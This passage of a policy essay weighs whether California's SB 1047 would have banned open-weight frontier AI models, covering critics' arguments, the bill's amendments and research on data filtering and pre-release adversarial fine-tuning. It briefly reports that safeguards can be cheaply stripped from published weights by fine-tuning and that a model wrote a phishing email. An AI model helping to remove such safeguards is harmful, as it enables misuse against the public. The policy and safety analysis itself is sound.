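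Howard also argued that people should be able to change a model's trained behavior, citing the Chinese model Qwen 2, which denied that detention camps for Uyghurs existed in Xinjiang. A modified version, made with about 0.03 percent of the original training time, described the detentions and reports of abuse. A rule requiring developers to prevent all such changes would also have protected censorship. SB 1047 was narrower and concerned only modifications that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

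Andrew Ng made a similar argument in his newsletter, *The Batch*, in June 2024, saying that legislators should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. His example was an electric motor, which people can build into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that holding the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb would discourage useful motors without addressing the person who built it.

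These arguments work well for companies that deploy AI openly and want to obey the law. A bank that uses a model to assess loans knows more about its system than the model's developer does, and regulators can find the bank. The arguments are much weaker for someone who downloads a model to attack a power grid. That person is also deploying a system, but will ignore the rules for deployers. Howard conceded that another developer could always remove a system's safeguards, and that regulation can only define what is legal.

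When someone deliberately misuses a model, the developer may be the last law-abiding party who could have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly giving the world all of a model's capabilities, including those that malicious fine-tuning can bring out, so release matters even though the weights do nothing by themselves. Ng's comparison of a model to a motor is a good one unless the model gives an attacker expert help unavailable elsewhere, which the bill's tests were meant to determine.

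Howard's objection also depended partly on the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence model", which he thought might not include a base model that only predicts the next word. He later added that, according to the Assembly committee, the drafters had meant that definition to describe systems. The committee rewrote it as a definition of "artificial intelligence", but legislators did not adopt Howard's proposal, and the duties still applied when a developer made a covered model available to the public.

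### What developers can do before publishing

Howard's claim that developers cannot install safeguards in a model was close to true in 2024, because fine-tuning can undo the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. Researchers have since made more progress by keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model from the beginning.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. It then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Combining filtering with those safeguards helped further. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool.

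*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) reports similar work on models that learn patterns in proteins instead of human language. The researchers trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters and left out different sets of viral proteins, from all of them to only those of viruses that infect humans. In models with at least 35 million parameters, filtering worsened performance on viral proteins without damaging performance on others, and the effect was stronger in larger models. The paper calls strict filtering the most tamper-resistant safeguard so far, but still describes the protection of open-weight models as an unsolved problem.

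These tests involved very little tampering by SB 1047's standards. Fine-tuning a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2×10^19 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. The bill made the original developer responsible for fine-tuning of up to 3×10^25 FLOP, more than two million times as much. Even fine-tuning the 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier example on 300 million tokens would take only about one forty-thousandth of that threshold. The experiments show that filtering makes misuse harder, but not that it would withstand everything the bill asked developers to consider.

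Developers can also modify a model as an attacker would before they publish it. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at biology and cybersecurity tasks and measured the result. The altered model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level in both areas. It added at most slightly to the biological capabilities already available from other open-weight models. OpenAI used these findings in deciding to publish.

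This is more informative than testing only the version the developer means to release, because it measures what a determined user could turn the model into. It also fits SB 1047's requirement to assess the risks of post-training modifications. But the developer has to guess how hard others will try to modify it. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the risk from an open-weight model depends partly on the resources and goals of people outside the developer's control. Ramakrishnan adds that the best ways to bring out a model's abilities may become known only after release.

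A reasonable-care standard would have reflected this research without an amendment. In 2024, a developer could have argued that no durable safeguard existed for open weights. A developer publishing a covered model in late 2026 would have to explain any failure to consider filtering its data or to test a deliberately altered version. Neither practice would automatically be required. Nobody has shown that filtering works as well in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP as in one with 6.9 billion parameters, and filtering works better against some dangers than others. A developer can leave out much of the literature on dangerous viruses and still have a useful general model, but it is harder to leave out the programming knowledge behind cyberattacks because people need the same knowledge to repair software.

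According to a commentary in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have failed because experts are so divided. SB 1047's comparison with other developers would have been a weak guide if those developers' methods had varied widely.

Filtering also affects when a developer has to take care, because it works only if the developer chooses the data before the main training run. A company that trains a model first and decides later to publish it may have missed its best opportunity. The final bill still required a safety protocol before training, which made sense for a developer planning an open-weight release, though critics had reason to mock the early requirement to certify a model's safety before it existed.

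## Would SB 1047 have been a de facto ban on open-weight frontier models?

No clause in SB 1047 forbade developers to publish weights, and Wiener spoke well of open models, as the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted. Opponents said the bill would still end open release at the frontier. Within days of the bill's introduction, policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*, a post on his newsletter Hyperdimensional, that it would "effectively outlaw all new open source AI models".

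Critics who called the bill a de facto ban meant at least three different things:

- Impossibility: nobody could publish a covered model's weights and comply.
- Weakness: developers could comply, but only with models too weak to be dangerous, and so too weak to be at the frontier.
- Deterrence: developers could comply with strong models too, but no sensible firm would take the legal risk.

### Was compliance impossible?

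The impossibility claim rests mainly on the shutdown clause:

1. A developer must be able to shut down every copy of its covered model.
2. Nobody can shut down copies on other people's machines.
3. So a developer that publishes the weights cannot comply.

The final text of SB 1047 required a shutdown capability only for copies of a model that the developer controlled. Nobody disputes that developers can't shut down other people's copies, but the final text didn't require them to, so that objection doesn't apply to it.

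Prominent critics used the kill-switch objection long after legislators had begun to fix the wording. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024 that the bill required kill switches, and that no entrepreneur would build a product around a system whose developer "could pull the plug at any time" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Wiener replied in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that this was inaccurate, because the duty ended once a model had left the developer's possession. Marcus gave Li much the same answer in *Dear Fei-Fei*.

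Lofgren and Li had some excuse. Brookings called it "ambiguous" whether Li had misrepresented the bill, since the definition still had a gap when she wrote. The August amendments removed that excuse. Even so, the law professor Mark Lemley said in the Stanford Law School interview *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source companies would find it essentially impossible to ensure that an off switch worked. He added that the bill's drafters had reduced the harm to open source but that compliance would still be a significant burden.

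The claim that SB 1047 would have been a de facto ban on open-weight frontier models is much stronger for the February draft than for later versions. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, a newsletter post that supports both the bill and open weights, called the original shutdown wording incompatible with open models and the later wording reasonable.

Ball found another obstacle in that draft, which required a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities to "prevent an individual from being able to use" them to cause a critical harm, whether in the original model or in a derivative. Read literally, this requirement is impossible to meet for anyone who has published the weights. By June, the bill instead required developers to implement "reasonable safeguards".

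A developer that could rule out hazardous capabilities was exempt from these duties, but Ball doubted that anyone honestly could. He asked GPT-4 to write an email from a wastewater plant's IT director telling staff to reset their passwords. The model produced a usable phishing email because nothing in the request looked malicious. Ball asked how a developer could rule out its model's use in an attack on infrastructure, especially if users could disable the model's safety features.

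That objection is fair, because excluding a possibility is a demanding standard. The phishing example is weaker, because criminals wrote phishing emails long before GPT-4 and the draft did not count harms that were about as easy to cause without a model.

Mowshowitz replied that the draft banned "zero existing" open-weight models. In Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz*, Ball answered that he was worried about future models and conceded that he should have written "new open-source foundation models". They also disagreed about how to read a bill. Mowshowitz thought Ball was assuming that officials would enforce every word without common sense. Ball replied that if enforcement depends on discretion, it matters whose. Ball's approach is safer for a company deciding whether to publish weights, since the company cannot count on a future prosecutor's restraint.

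### Could developers publish only weak models?

The weakness claim takes more steps:

1. The bill forbids releasing a covered model if there is an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative will cause or materially enable a critical harm.
2. Anyone can cheaply remove the safeguards from published weights.
3. So a developer must judge a published model by what it can do without safeguards.
4. Without safeguards, any frontier model could help someone cause a critical harm.
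5. A model that could help someone cause a critical harm poses an unreasonable risk.
6. So developers can publish only models that are well behind the frontier.

Howard argued that a requirement to show that models are safe before release "means that they can't be released at all". Ng reached the same conclusion in *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California’s Proposed AI Law is Bad* through a comparison with motors. He argued that motor makers facing liability for every harmful use would close down or build motors too small to be useful.

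The first three steps are well supported. The release rule is in the final text. Brookings reported that committed individuals could strip safeguards from the leading open models of 2024 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. Ng wrote that there was no known defense against this kind of fine-tuning, and the partial defenses researchers have since developed do not weaken this point much. The California Legislature also made the third step almost explicit by including "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" among the modifications that developers had to test for.

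The fourth step, that any frontier model could help cause a critical harm, is an empirical claim. Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended* that users could already trick nearly all models into giving "precise instructions" for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, depending on how a court interpreted that phrase. But instructions alone were not a critical harm under the bill, which also required a disaster of a certain scale. The bill's exclusion for public information might also have covered some of the instructions.

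The best evidence against the fourth step, at least for 2025, is OpenAI's finding that even a deliberately altered gpt-oss-120b added little danger. The model was far too small for the bill to cover, but it was useful. It passed roughly the test the bill would have required, though a much more capable model might not.

A coalition of business groups raised a harder case in a letter hosted by CCIA (2024), a technology trade association. Someone could fine-tune a published model on data about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons that the original developer had left out. The bill's final text offered some protection, since it excluded harms that the developer's own creation or release of the model did not materially enable. The developer would have a good defense if the added data contributed nearly all of the dangerous capability, but a weaker one if the data was useless without a very capable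 model to learn from it.

The argument goes wrong mainly at the fifth step, which treats any ability to contribute to a disaster as an unreasonable risk. Under the final bill, the likelihood of harm mattered, and developers had to take reasonable care, not prove safety. In a letter dated 23 August 2024, after Wiener had changed the standard to reasonable care, the coalition still compared the bill to a law that made engine designers "guarantee" that nobody could misuse an engine and held them "automatically liable" if somebody did. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had already described the release rule in June as a prohibition "only in extreme cases".

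Mowshowitz applied the bill's limits on causation to fine-tuned copies. In his view, Meta had no problem under the bill if attackers could have done the same damage without Llama, even if Meta could do nothing to stop the misuse.

A reasonable-care standard also addresses two of the critics' points about benefits. Ng argued that AI models, like motors, have vastly more beneficial uses than harmful ones. Counting uses is misleading when one of them could kill thousands of people, but a court weighing reasonable care would consider the benefits. Ball complained that the bill did not address safeguards that make a model perform worse. Mowshowitz answered that reasonable care already involves weighing drawbacks against benefits. He is right about ordinary negligence law, although the bill could have made this explicit.

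A narrower version of the weakness claim is correct. If a model without its safeguards would give attackers serious help they could not get elsewhere, and no durable safeguard existed, the bill would in effect have banned its developer from publishing the weights. The developer could still have served the model from its own machines with filters and monitoring.

### Did those releases deserve to be stopped?

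Mowshowitz accepted this consequence, writing that the bill would slow AI substantially only if a company meant to release a model that it could not release with reasonable care. His advice to that company was "Don't do that!" If the bill hampered open models more than closed ones, he wrote, this would be "exactly because and to the extent that" open models were more dangerous. He added that anyone who wanted negligent releases to go ahead should say so openly.

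Ball listed several "maybes": models might become too dangerous to release without extensive testing, open release might become too risky, and a company like Meta might ignore safety and publish anyway. If all of that were true, he conceded, the amended bill would be "among the lightest touch ways" to reduce the danger. He did not think all of that was true in 2024, and he thought laws should respond to known facts instead of predictions. So Ball and Mowshowitz mostly agreed about what to do with a demonstrably dangerous open model, but disagreed about whether to legislate before anyone had one.

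Lofgren took a similar position. She acknowledged that the risks might justify restricting open models with dangerous capabilities, but said the current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July 2024 report in which the federal National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them for now. The report is good evidence about the models of 2024, but weaker evidence about SB 1047, which was aimed at models larger than nearly all of those.

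The critics' better reply is that nobody could have identified the dangerous releases in advance. Lofgren pointed out that developers had no standardized tests for confidently determining whether a model might cause a critical harm. Ng wrote that even leading researchers weren't sure what harms models might enable. If that is right, a rule against unreasonable releases would also stop some harmless ones, because cautious companies would withhold any model they were unsure about.

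Wiener answered that the largest developers had already promised the White House, and governments at a summit in Seoul, that they would run such tests. The US standards agency had also published detailed draft guidance. He said that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never act.

Neither side's argument settles the matter. Because of uncertainty, a rule will stop some good releases, but without one companies will publish some bad ones. A company that wrongly withholds a model can still publish it six months later, after better tests, but it can't take back weights it has already published. This favors some delay when a model's abilities are really unclear, but not indefinite withholding, because researchers and small businesses lose something every month they go without the model.

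### Would a sensible firm have taken the risk?

The deterrence claim is the hardest to dismiss, because it can be true even if the critics were wrong about what the bill required:

1. A developer cannot know in advance whether a court will find its care reasonable.
2. If it loses, it may owe damages far larger than anything it gained by publishing.
3. It can avoid most of this risk by serving the model instead.
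4. So a sensible developer will not publish a covered model.

In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng described a scenario in which a company takes safeguards it believes are reasonable, but an aggressive prosecutor persuades a jury otherwise several years later, after opinion about AI has shifted. He predicted that this risk would lead some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". Lofgren called an end to open releases the "natural response". In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, Li (2024) wrote that developers would "pull back and act defensively", and in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech*, Brooks (2024) feared the same for open releases. Brooks was head of public policy at Stability AI, which publishes image models.

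Li's warning of a "death knell" for academic AI depends on this claim as well. The bill imposed no duties on students who study open-weight models. It could have hurt them only if companies had stopped publishing the models they study.

Part of Ng's case rests on a misleading quotation. To show that the bill was unclear, he quoted the duty to protect "all covered model derivatives" against misuse and unsafe modification, with an ellipsis after "derivatives". In the final text, the next words are "controlled by the developer", which also appear in the committee's June summary of the duty.

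Ball made a stronger argument from the bill's text, which required developers to send the Attorney General an annual assessment of the risk that their safety protocol might not be enough to prevent critical harm. An honest open-weight developer would have to write that it could not monitor or correct published copies of its model. Ball predicted that developers' assessments "can and will be used against them". He feared that this would effectively create strict liability, especially for open models. But the same records would also help a careful developer show reasonable care.

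Brookings made the most important objection to the deterrence claim. Negligence law already exposed developers to unlimited damages, so the bill mattered only to the extent that it added to that exposure. A simple calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a firm has trained a covered model and is deciding whether to publish the weights or only serve the model. On expected cost alone, it should publish if

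G > p × q × D

where

- G is what the firm itself gains by publishing;
- p is the added probability that publishing leads to a disaster which the model materially enables;
- q is the probability that the firm has to pay if this happens;
- D is the amount it would pay.

Most of SB 1047's compliance costs would not have been specific to open-weight release, because a firm would have owed the protocol, the tests and the audit even if it only served the model. These costs would probably have been modest anyway. Mowshowitz cited a lightly traded prediction market that put the chance of an audit being available for under $500,000 at 81 percent.

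Suppose the firm gains $100 million by publishing and would have to pay $50 billion if held liable for the disaster. Suppose also that its chance of being held liable is 20 percent under ordinary negligence law and 50 percent under SB 1047, because the Attorney General can sue and use the firm's own records as evidence. The bill's civil penalty, about $14 million for a first violation, is too small to affect the result.

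Under ordinary law, the firm should publish if it estimates the added risk of disaster at less than 1 percent ($100 million divided by 20 percent of $50 billion). Under SB 1047, the estimate has to be below 0.4 percent. The bill therefore changes the decision only if the estimate is between 0.4 and 1 percent.

All of these inputs are guesses. The table varies one or two of them at a time and shows the highest risk at which publishing is still worthwhile.

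| Assumptions | Ordinary negligence law | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Example above | 1% | 0.4% |
| The bill works almost like strict liability (90% chance of paying) | 1% | 0.22% |
| The firm's records help its defense (10% chance of paying under the bill) | 1% | 2% |
| The firm gains $1 billion by publishing | 10% | 4% |
| The firm is a start-up with only $2 billion to lose | 25% | 10% |
| The disaster costs $500 million | 100% | 40% |

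Deterrence is strongest for a very rich company that gains little from publishing and expects courts to be harsh. Meta, the leading American publisher of large open-weight models, could have fit that description in 2024. Deterrence is weak for a start-up because it cannot lose more than it has, though its directors may fear bankruptcy more than this calculation implies. The claim that "no sensible firm" would publish is therefore too strong. The figures may also overstate the risk of publishing, since victims often struggle to trace harm to a downloaded model.

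The example also shows how the bill could have stopped a worthwhile release. If a firm puts the added risk at 0.5 percent, the expected harm is $250 million. Under ordinary law the firm expects to pay $50 million, less than its $100 million gain, so it publishes. Under SB 1047 it expects to pay $125 million, so it withholds the model. Withholding is the right result if the rest of society would have gained only $50 million from open access, but it is a serious loss if researchers, competitors and users would have gained $1 billion.

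The firm's incentives are skewed because it pays for the harm but receives only part of the benefit. A court that applied the reasonable care standard properly would count the public's gains and might well find publishing reasonable. In that case, the fear that the court will get it wrong is what deters the firm, which was Ng's point about juries and hindsight.

Lofgren gave one example of a company responding to legal uncertainty in this way. Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. But a developer could not easily have avoided California. Wiener noted that the bill applied to companies doing business in the state, wherever they trained their models, and Mowshowitz wrote that a developer cannot release a model openly in Texas while keeping it closed in California.

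### What American developers did without the bill

Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can observe how developers would have behaved under it. Their later decisions show how many open releases it could have stopped. The table lists the main decisions by three American companies that had published large models or promised to.

| Developer and model | Weights | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 4 Scout and Maverick (April 2025) | Published | Far below 10^26 FLOP |
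| Meta, Llama 4 Behemoth (previewed April 2025) | Withheld | About 5×10^25 FLOP |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | Published | About 5×10^24 FLOP |
| xAI, Grok 2.5 (August 2025) | Published | Probably below 10^26 FLOP |
| xAI, Grok 3 | Promised, apparently not published | Very likely above 10^26 FLOP |
| Meta, Muse Spark (April 2026) | Withheld | Not disclosed |

The Behemoth figure is an estimate based on Meta's description of a model with 288 billion active parameters and more than 30 trillion training tokens, assuming six operations per parameter per token. On that estimate, SB 1047 would not have covered even Behemoth.

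Meta's change of course matters most, because critics had Meta in mind when they predicted the end of open releases. Press reports in 2025 attributed Behemoth's delay to disappointing performance. That July, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" because of new safety concerns. At about the same time, he told investors that some models were becoming too big for most people to run and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

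OpenAI, by contrast, published its first large open-weight language model in years. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had delayed the release in July 2025 for more safety tests, saying the company could not take the weights back once they were out. When the model came out, he said he wanted people to build on openly available AI made in the United States. Elon Musk's xAI has made a practice of publishing older models once newer ones have replaced them.

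Liability under state law appears in none of these explanations. Commercial interest and safety concerns were enough to keep the largest American models closed. This weakens the claim that American companies would have kept publishing their best models without SB 1047. The bill could still have had an effect, since a company already hesitant to publish might have been easier to deter.

Grok 3 is the closest thing to a test case. If xAI published its weights now, Grok 3 would be an old model competing with the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2, which performs about as well as the newer Grok 4. Under SB 1047, xAI could have argued that Grok 3 added little danger beyond that of models anyone could already download. A developer might therefore have complied by publishing a covered model a year or two late. That delay would have hurt people who wanted open models at the frontier, but it would have been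 much less restrictive than a ban. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, endorsed the bill in August 2024.

Howard also predicted that if California restricted open models, Americans who wanted full access to a model's weights would have to rely increasingly on Chinese software. California did not restrict them, and Chinese laboratories took the lead in open weights anyway. Four of the five strong open-weight models in Epoch AI's May 2026 estimates were Chinese. SB 1047 might have widened that lead.

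### How the claims fare against each draft

Deterrence was a more serious problem in the earlier drafts, partly because they included a perjury clause. Ball warned in February that developers who were wrong about a model's safety risked four years in prison, and Ng told readers in the summer that they might face jail. Both overstated the danger. Brookings explained that perjury in California requires knowingly stating something false, and Ball himself wondered how an uncertain prediction could meet that test. Still, an executive might reasonably have refused to sign a safety statement under penalty of perjury. The August amendments removed the perjury clause and narrowed the civil penalties.

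| Draft | Impossibility | Weakness | Deterrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Arguable, unless the developer could rule out hazardous capabilities | Largely true | Strong |
| 5 June 2024 | False for copies under standard open licenses | Largely true for models without an exemption | Strong |
| Late June and July 2024 | False on the better reading, though the wording was unclear | Plausible, because the rule asked whether a model "can" enable harm | Strong |
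| Final text | False | True only of models that add serious danger and have no durable safeguards | Real for some rich firms, weak for most others |

Ball also softened his wording. In February he wrote that the bill would effectively outlaw new open models. By August he was saying that it would make open models at the future frontier "challenging, if not impossible." "Challenging" fairly describes the effect of the final text, but "impossible" would have been accurate only for models whose dangers developers could not reduce to a reasonable level before releasing them.

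## What the amendments gave open-source critics and what they cost

Legislators made most of the concessions in SB 1047 in three steps. Wiener amended the bill on 5 June 2024, the Assembly privacy committee rewrote much of it later that month, and Wiener announced the last large package of amendments on 15 August. Many of the June changes addressed complaints from people who publish or use open-weight models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and keeps their weights private, had more influence on the August package.

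### Who asked for what

In June, business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to the shutdown clause, the criminal penalties and the exemption that developers could claim before training. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California bill SB-1047* made similar complaints and also objected to the fees that developers would pay to support the Frontier Model Division, a new state office that would supervise them. The letter granted that the bill would not ban any existing open model, but called it "a gradual legislated phasing out" of open-source AI near the frontier.

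Wiener accepted the committee's June amendments at the hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) sent the Assembly Appropriations Committee a long list of further changes and promised to support the bill if legislators made all of them. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) sent Wiener their own shorter list on 8 August.

The table covers the main changes. Anthropic changed its position after the August package as a whole, without singling out one amendment as decisive.

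| Amendment | Objection | Who had asked | Who moved | Oversight given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June: cost floor of $100 million replaces the comparable-performance test | The bill would reach ever smaller developers | Start-up and open-source critics | No major critic | Duties for strong models that are cheap to train |
| June to August: shutdown limited to copies the developer controls | Nobody can switch off downloaded copies | Chamber of Commerce, open-source critics | No major critic | Little in practice, since the duty was impossible to meet |
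| June: a compute threshold for fine-tuning | Developers answered for other people's retraining | Mowshowitz, among others | No major critic | The original developer's duties for heavily retrained copies |
| June: early exemption abolished | Developers had to judge models that did not exist yet | Chamber of Commerce, R Street Institute coalition | Neither | None; more models had duties |
| August: $10 million floor for fine-tuning | Small fine-tuners might become developers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Duties for cheap but heavy fine-tuning |
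| August: reasonable care replaces reasonable assurance | The standard was vague or unattainable | Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face; Anthropic | Anthropic | A stricter standard |
| August: specific tests recorded before release, not before training | Nobody can settle the tests so early | Anthropic | Anthropic | A test plan fixed before the results |
| August: Frontier Model Division abolished | Too much discretion, too little expertise | Anthropic | Anthropic | A specialist regulator |
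| August: perjury clause removed | Executives might face prison | Anthropic, Chamber of Commerce | Anthropic | A personal criminal threat against false certificates |
| August: main civil penalties require harm or an imminent threat | The state could fine companies that had hurt nobody | Anthropic | Anthropic | Fines for skipped precautions |
| August: deletion and shutdown no longer named as remedies | Deletion would destroy a costly asset | Anthropic | Anthropic | Express authority for such orders |

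In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in June, the Chamber of Progress argued that the bill had become too lenient on modified models, which would encourage people to build on the largest companies' models instead of training new ones. The incentive was real but small, because a company training its own model also had no duties until it passed the bill's thresholds.

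### The Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face letter

The three organizations praised the proposed public computing cluster and thanked Wiener's staff for listening. They asked him to define "reasonable assurance" more fully, in consultation with the open-source, academic and business communities. The bill specified only that the term did not mean full or practical certainty, a definition they called open-ended in their letter. A week later Wiener replaced the term with "reasonable care" and added the list of considerations for judging it. The new standard was more familiar, though the organizations did not get the consultation they had requested. Nobody had yet applied the standard to published weights, so developers still could not look up how much testing was enough.

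The letter's next complaint was that, before training, a developer had to identify specific tests and results that would be "sufficient to provide reasonable assurance" against critical harm from the model and its derivatives. The California Legislature's final text required the developer at that stage only to describe a testing procedure that took reasonable care to evaluate the risk. The developer could record the specific tests and results later, before release, "as and when reasonably possible".

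This change removed the demand for tests that were certain to be sufficient, but the procedure still had to cover derivatives, which had worried the three organizations most. The change in timing came from Anthropic, which had pointed out that a training run can last months and that a developer cannot sensibly fix every test before it starts. The drawback is that a developer that doesn't have to name all its tests in advance can more easily drop the ones its model fails without disclosing it.

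The organizations also objected to the Frontier Model Division's power to change the compute thresholds starting in 2027. They expected start-ups, researchers and universities to pass the existing threshold soon, and asked for clear rules requiring regular threshold updates in consultation with academia, civil society, business and the open-source community. They added that regulators should "quickly follow suit" as models proved harmless.

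Much of this was already in the committee's June text, which required yearly updates and input from academics, industry and the open-source community. In August, Wiener cut the Division and gave the same task to the Government Operations Agency. The agency had to keep the definition current with technology and keep it focused on models that posed "significant risk".

No clause required raising a threshold once models of that size had proved safe, and on this point the drafts had moved away from what Mozilla wanted. The 5 June version required the Division to consider the compute used both by models found to have hazardous capabilities and by models found not to have them. The committee's rewrite, reproduced in its analysis, kept only the hazardous models, as did the final text. The final text also replaced the committee's phrase "the greatest risk" with "significant risk", which could cover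 more models.

The practical danger to universities was smaller than the letter implied, because the agency could not lower the $100 million floor, which the letter did not mention.

The letter's last specific request was to broaden the bill's definition of an open-source model, which required that people be free to modify and redistribute it. Many developers publish weights under licenses that forbid some uses, and the letter asked that the definition include their models. It suggested working with the Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit that maintains the standard definition for software, but legislators deleted the bill's definition instead.

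Little depended on the bill's definition of open source. The June text used the term to describe the work of an advisory committee on open-source AI, and exempted nobody from the bill's safety duties for publishing an open-source model. After the committee was dropped from the bill in August, the definition had no obvious use. A wider definition would have mattered if the committee had survived and the state had acted on its advice about tax credits for open developers.

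These requests stemmed from a broader one that Wiener did not grant. The organizations wanted the bill to divide responsibility among everyone involved in building and using a model, according to what each could technically do. They compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note.

Anthropic had answered a similar comparison in its July letter. It wrote that courts would not blame a laptop manufacturer for a terrorist attack planned on one of its laptops, because the manufacturer could not realistically have prevented the attack. AI systems are different because developers can train them to refuse. That is a good reason to put a duty on developers, but a weaker one when the weights are open, because users can undo the training. Sometimes the only dependable precaution is not to publish the weights, and the three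 organizations disagreed with the bill's supporters about whether the law should ever require that.

### Mozilla's appeal to the governor

After the bill passed, Mozilla (2024) updated its post about the letter, linking to a new statement and expressing hope that Newsom would consider the harm to open source. In the statement, Mozilla thanked Wiener for "many of the positive changes" and asked the governor to "pursue alternatives". Mozilla avoided the word "veto", but signing the bill would hardly have been consistent with that request.

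Mozilla singled out only the provision on thresholds. It objected that the Board of Frontier Models would oversee the thresholds without any statutory requirement to update them "as AI proves safe". This was a fair reading, given how the drafts had changed. It is less clear that the flaw justified rejecting the whole bill, since a one-sentence amendment the following year could have fixed it.

Mozilla's larger objection was that the bill would further concentrate control of AI in a few big companies, harming open source and making AI "less safe — not more". Mozilla was repeating the deterrence argument, and it did not discuss the change to reasonable care in its statement.

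Some coverage of the bill was also out of date. After the legislature voted, IAPP's *California awaits fate of legislature-approved AI safety bill* still reported the three organizations' complaint about vague definitions, although the definition they had quoted was no longer in the bill.

### What Anthropic obtained

Anthropic's main request was to move enforcement from before a disaster to after it. Companies would have to publish a safety protocol and be honest about it, but the state would not dictate its contents. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic reasoned that safety testing still required original research, so officials might well prescribe the wrong methods.

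Calvin's overview of the August amendments includes many of the changes Anthropic requested: no Frontier Model Division, perjury clause, or uniform price lists for AI developers and cloud companies; published protocols; and a narrower civil penalty. Wiener said in a statement on 15 August that the package did not contain "100% of the changes requested by Anthropic". The part of his statement quoted in TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* does not name an open-source organization.

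Calvin lists the $10 million fine-tuning floor under the heading "Open-source", and it protected people who adapt open models. But Anthropic had proposed the figure in July, as part of a threshold of $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. If legislators had used that rule in place of the compute threshold, many fine-tuners would have been worse off. At the prices in the earlier example, someone adapting a model that cost $139 million would have counted as a developer after spending about $14 million, compared with $42 million under the final bill. Anthropic's rule would have set a higher threshold only for models that cost more than about $417 million.

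Anthropic's proposal for the coverage thresholds was better for open-source developers than the final text. It would have let the Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would have prevented the state from extending the bill to smaller models by regulation. The final text allowed changes in both directions.

Anthropic also failed to remove the duty on cloud companies to identify large customers, extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days, or end enforcement before harm occurred. The amendments ruled out only the main penalties before a catastrophe, although Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported that the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices at that stage. In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) complained that the attorney general kept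 "broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief".

Most of the concessions that responded most directly to open-source complaints came before Anthropic's letter. They include the limits on the shutdown requirement, the first fine-tuning thresholds and the removal of a duty to trace harm to individual users. The August floor and the rule that one person must reach the whole fine-tuning threshold added to these concessions. Most of the changes to enforcement came from the list of requests by Anthropic, a closed developer.

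### A seat on the board and a lost committee

The privacy committee created the Board of Frontier Models in June because its own amendments had given the Division the power to change the thresholds and accredit auditors. The committee hoped a board with varied members would keep the Division "fair and free of bias". One of the five seats went to a member of the open-source community, whom the governor would appoint and the Senate confirm.

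In August, Wiener expanded the board to nine. The new members were mostly experts in weapons, critical infrastructure and AI safety, so the open-source member's share of the votes fell from a fifth to a ninth. The final composition was:

- one member each from the open-source community and the AI industry;
- one expert each in AI safety, the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
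- two academics with expertise in AI, whom the Assembly's Speaker would choose;
- two people whom the Senate Rules Committee would choose.

The board would have had to approve the agency's thresholds, audit rules and safety guidance before they took effect, so the seat carried real power. But the bill did not define the open-source community, so a governor could have chosen someone who had written ordinary software for decades and never trained a model. Members could not have a financial interest in any entity the board regulated. This would have ruled out a Meta employee with Meta shares if Meta trained a covered model, but a researcher at a small nonprofit would have been eligible.

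Members' independence was also limited. Each served at the pleasure of whoever had appointed them, so a governor could have removed an open-source member whose votes the governor disliked. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* had criticized the agency in the July version as politically controlled and lacking term limits. The final text limited members to eight consecutive years.

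Amendments that summer removed the advisory committee on open-source AI from the bill, along with the Division that would have appointed it. Under the June text, the committee would have written guidelines that developers of less dangerous open models could use to test them, advised the legislature on incentives such as tax credits, and advised the Division on future policy. It would have had no power to block anything, and much of its work would have concerned models outside the bill. Still, it would have been the only state body devoted to open-source AI, so a change meant to answer critics of the new regulator also took away open-source developers' own forum.

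### What the state gave up

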